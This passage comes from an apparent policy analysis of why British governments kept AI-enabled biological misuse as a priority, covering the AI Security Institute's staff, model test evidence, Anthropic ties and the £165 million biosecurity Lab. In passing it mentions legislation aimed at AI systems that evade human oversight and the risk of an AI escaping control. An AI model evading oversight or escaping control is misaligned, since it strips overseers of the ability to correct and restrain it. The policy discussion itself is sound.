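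The money he cited that day followed the same order. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This may include some of the money from the October plan, so adding the two sums could count some money twice. The Prime Minister's Office did not list biosecurity among the purposes.

One hearing, held days after a large cyber attack, is a poor guide to a government's overall priorities. But Burnham had taken "considerable advice" beforehand and meant his remarks to start "a new conversation", so he chose his subject deliberately. He nearly reversed the order in which Sunak had listed the risks in October 2023. This is some support for the view that biology came first because of Sunak, though its presence on the list did not depend on him.

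Cyber defence legislation was also further along than legislation on biology. The government had a bill before Parliament that would require essential services to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, and it was considering changes to cover AI systems that evade human oversight. It was still deciding what a bill on biology might contain.

### The people who stayed

Some of the people who had built Sunak's AI policy were still running it under Labour. Henry de Zoete, once Sunak's AI adviser, was a director of the institute and signed letters to the Labour prime minister. Nate Burnikell, the other director, had come from the Taskforce.

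Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, still spoke for the institute when Kyle renamed it. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, joined the Taskforce in 2023 and became the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became Starmer's AI adviser. Even Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, returned to write Starmer's plan for using AI to raise growth.

The changes of prime minister are a limited test of whether the priority can last, because so many of the same officials stayed and it may depend heavily on them. None of the five is a biosecurity specialist, however, so their staying explains why Britain kept testing frontier models better than it explains why biology remained among the tests. Specialists who had moved closer to the government might explain that. Sophie Rose left a think tank to head the Chem Bio team, and Jonas Sandbrink moved to work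 on the institute's tests. Nobody can yet tell whether the priority would survive without these specialists.

The November letter also shows that the institute's leaders can change their emphasis. De Zoete helped Sunak organise a summit at which misuse, including biological misuse, was one of two main subjects. Three years later, he and Burnikell chose to brief a new prime minister on AI systems that build their successors. If they had been attached to the issue of biological weapons, the letter would have been a good opportunity to press it.

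The institute is a more convincing reason for the priority's survival. It had a budget, specialists, private test questions and working relationships with the companies. A government that wanted to drop biological misuse would have had to dismiss people who were producing results, while keeping them required no decision. The institute had also become useful to ministers for other reasons. Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset", according to Byrne, and offered its expertise to other countries as part of his plans for the G20.

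### Whether new evidence kept it there

Evidence explains the later decisions better than the earlier ones. When Kyle kept chemical and biological weapons at the top of the list in February 2025, Anthropic had not yet published its trial of AI help with acquiring biological weapons, and the institute would not publish its first overview of two years of tests for another ten months. But ministers had access to the institute's unpublished results, so Kyle may well have known that models were beating experts on biology questions.

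By October 2026 ministers had more evidence, but it was mixed. Models had improved greatly on biology tests, while the American trial had found that they gave beginners no clear benefit in the laboratory. A government guided only by the evidence might have waited for a larger trial before spending £165 million.

The government could also have put more of the money into cyber defence, where attacks were already happening. One good reason not to is that a vaccine programme takes years, so officials who wait for the first biological attack will be too late. A laboratory for early detection and vaccines is also worth having even if the danger from AI turns out to be small, because natural epidemics will continue. This makes the Lab a fairly low-risk choice for ministers who doubt the evidence on beginners and chatbots.

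### A danger that is good for business

Protecting against biological misuse fitted both governments' hopes for economic growth unusually well. A country protects people from an engineered virus by buying tests, vaccines and genetic sequencing, which British companies would like to sell. A finance ministry will find this easier to support than protection from an AI system that escapes control, which might require restricting the companies developing AI.

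Several features of the policy fit this account. The Treasury announced the Lab's funding as part of a plan for AI, and the Cabinet Office wants the Lab to work at the speed of a "frontier AI–bio company" and make Britain the world leader in the field. The Lab will also help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs. In July, Jones had listed "backing British companies" alongside defences against AI-assisted threats. Kyle's February 2025 announcement had "unleash growth" in its title and came with a new agreement between the government and Anthropic.

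Close relations with AI companies risk creating conflicts of interest. Anthropic has promised the Lab up to £100 million in credits and support, while the AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's models. Sunak advises the company, and by September 2026 Clifford had taken a job there. Clifford intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Seven weeks after the House of Commons letter, Anthropic was one of the Lab's two main backers.

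No public evidence links Clifford or Sunak to that arrangement. The companies' influence on Burnham is better documented. On the Saturday before the hearing, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023. Burnham told MPs that he had intervened partly because of these conversations, in which even people in the industry were worried about how quickly it was moving. If prime ministers adopt the company heads' concerns, the prominence of biology in their speeches will depend on what worries the industry.

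Industrial policy best explains the size of the October package, but it explains little about the years before. Starmer's government kept biological misuse on the institute's list when doing so cost almost nothing, and the institute's existence is enough to explain that. Officials and ministers needed a further reason to spend £165 million on biosecurity, and they had one in a laboratory that might also help the life sciences industry.

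### AI money for biodefence

In 2023 Britain's biodefence bodies made little visible contribution to the government's concern about AI. By late 2026 money from an AI plan was going to a biosecurity laboratory. Officials had modelled the laboratory on the AI Security Institute, with similar independence and similar hopes of recruiting from industry. This is the reverse of the order in the readiness thesis, which holds that capable biodefence institutions come first and attention to AI follows.

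The older bodies are benefiting too. The UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl belong to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative with the Lab. This gives them a partner with access to the leading AI models, and they may also get some of the £65 million in other biosecurity money. The government had also begun to cite the threat from AI to justify disease surveillance, which officials had wanted since the pandemic for other reasons.

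The total of £165 million is modest beside Britain's existing biosecurity spending, which was £1.5 billion a year in 2023. It equals 11 per cent of one year's spending, or less than 4 per cent a year if spread over three years. Most of the recent growth in biodefence has other causes. Ministers backed a pandemic strategy with around £1 billion in March 2026, according to the UK Government, and much of the promised laboratory building is for animal health.

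Much of what the Lab will do could have won support without fears about AI. Tony Blair and William Hague had asked in 2025 for a British fund to develop medical products for emergencies, and COVID-19 had shown the need for faster vaccines before ChatGPT existed. In Kingdon's terms, the solution already existed, and AI may have been the problem that got it funded.

The Lab is harder to explain that way. Without the concern about AI, the government might have given another £100 million to the UK Health Security Agency or Porton Down, which already had the laboratories and staff. Instead it created a new organisation around frontier AI models, in partnership with the companies that make them. Concern about AI therefore added a new part to the biodefence apparatus, and probably brought forward some money that existing organisations had wanted for years.
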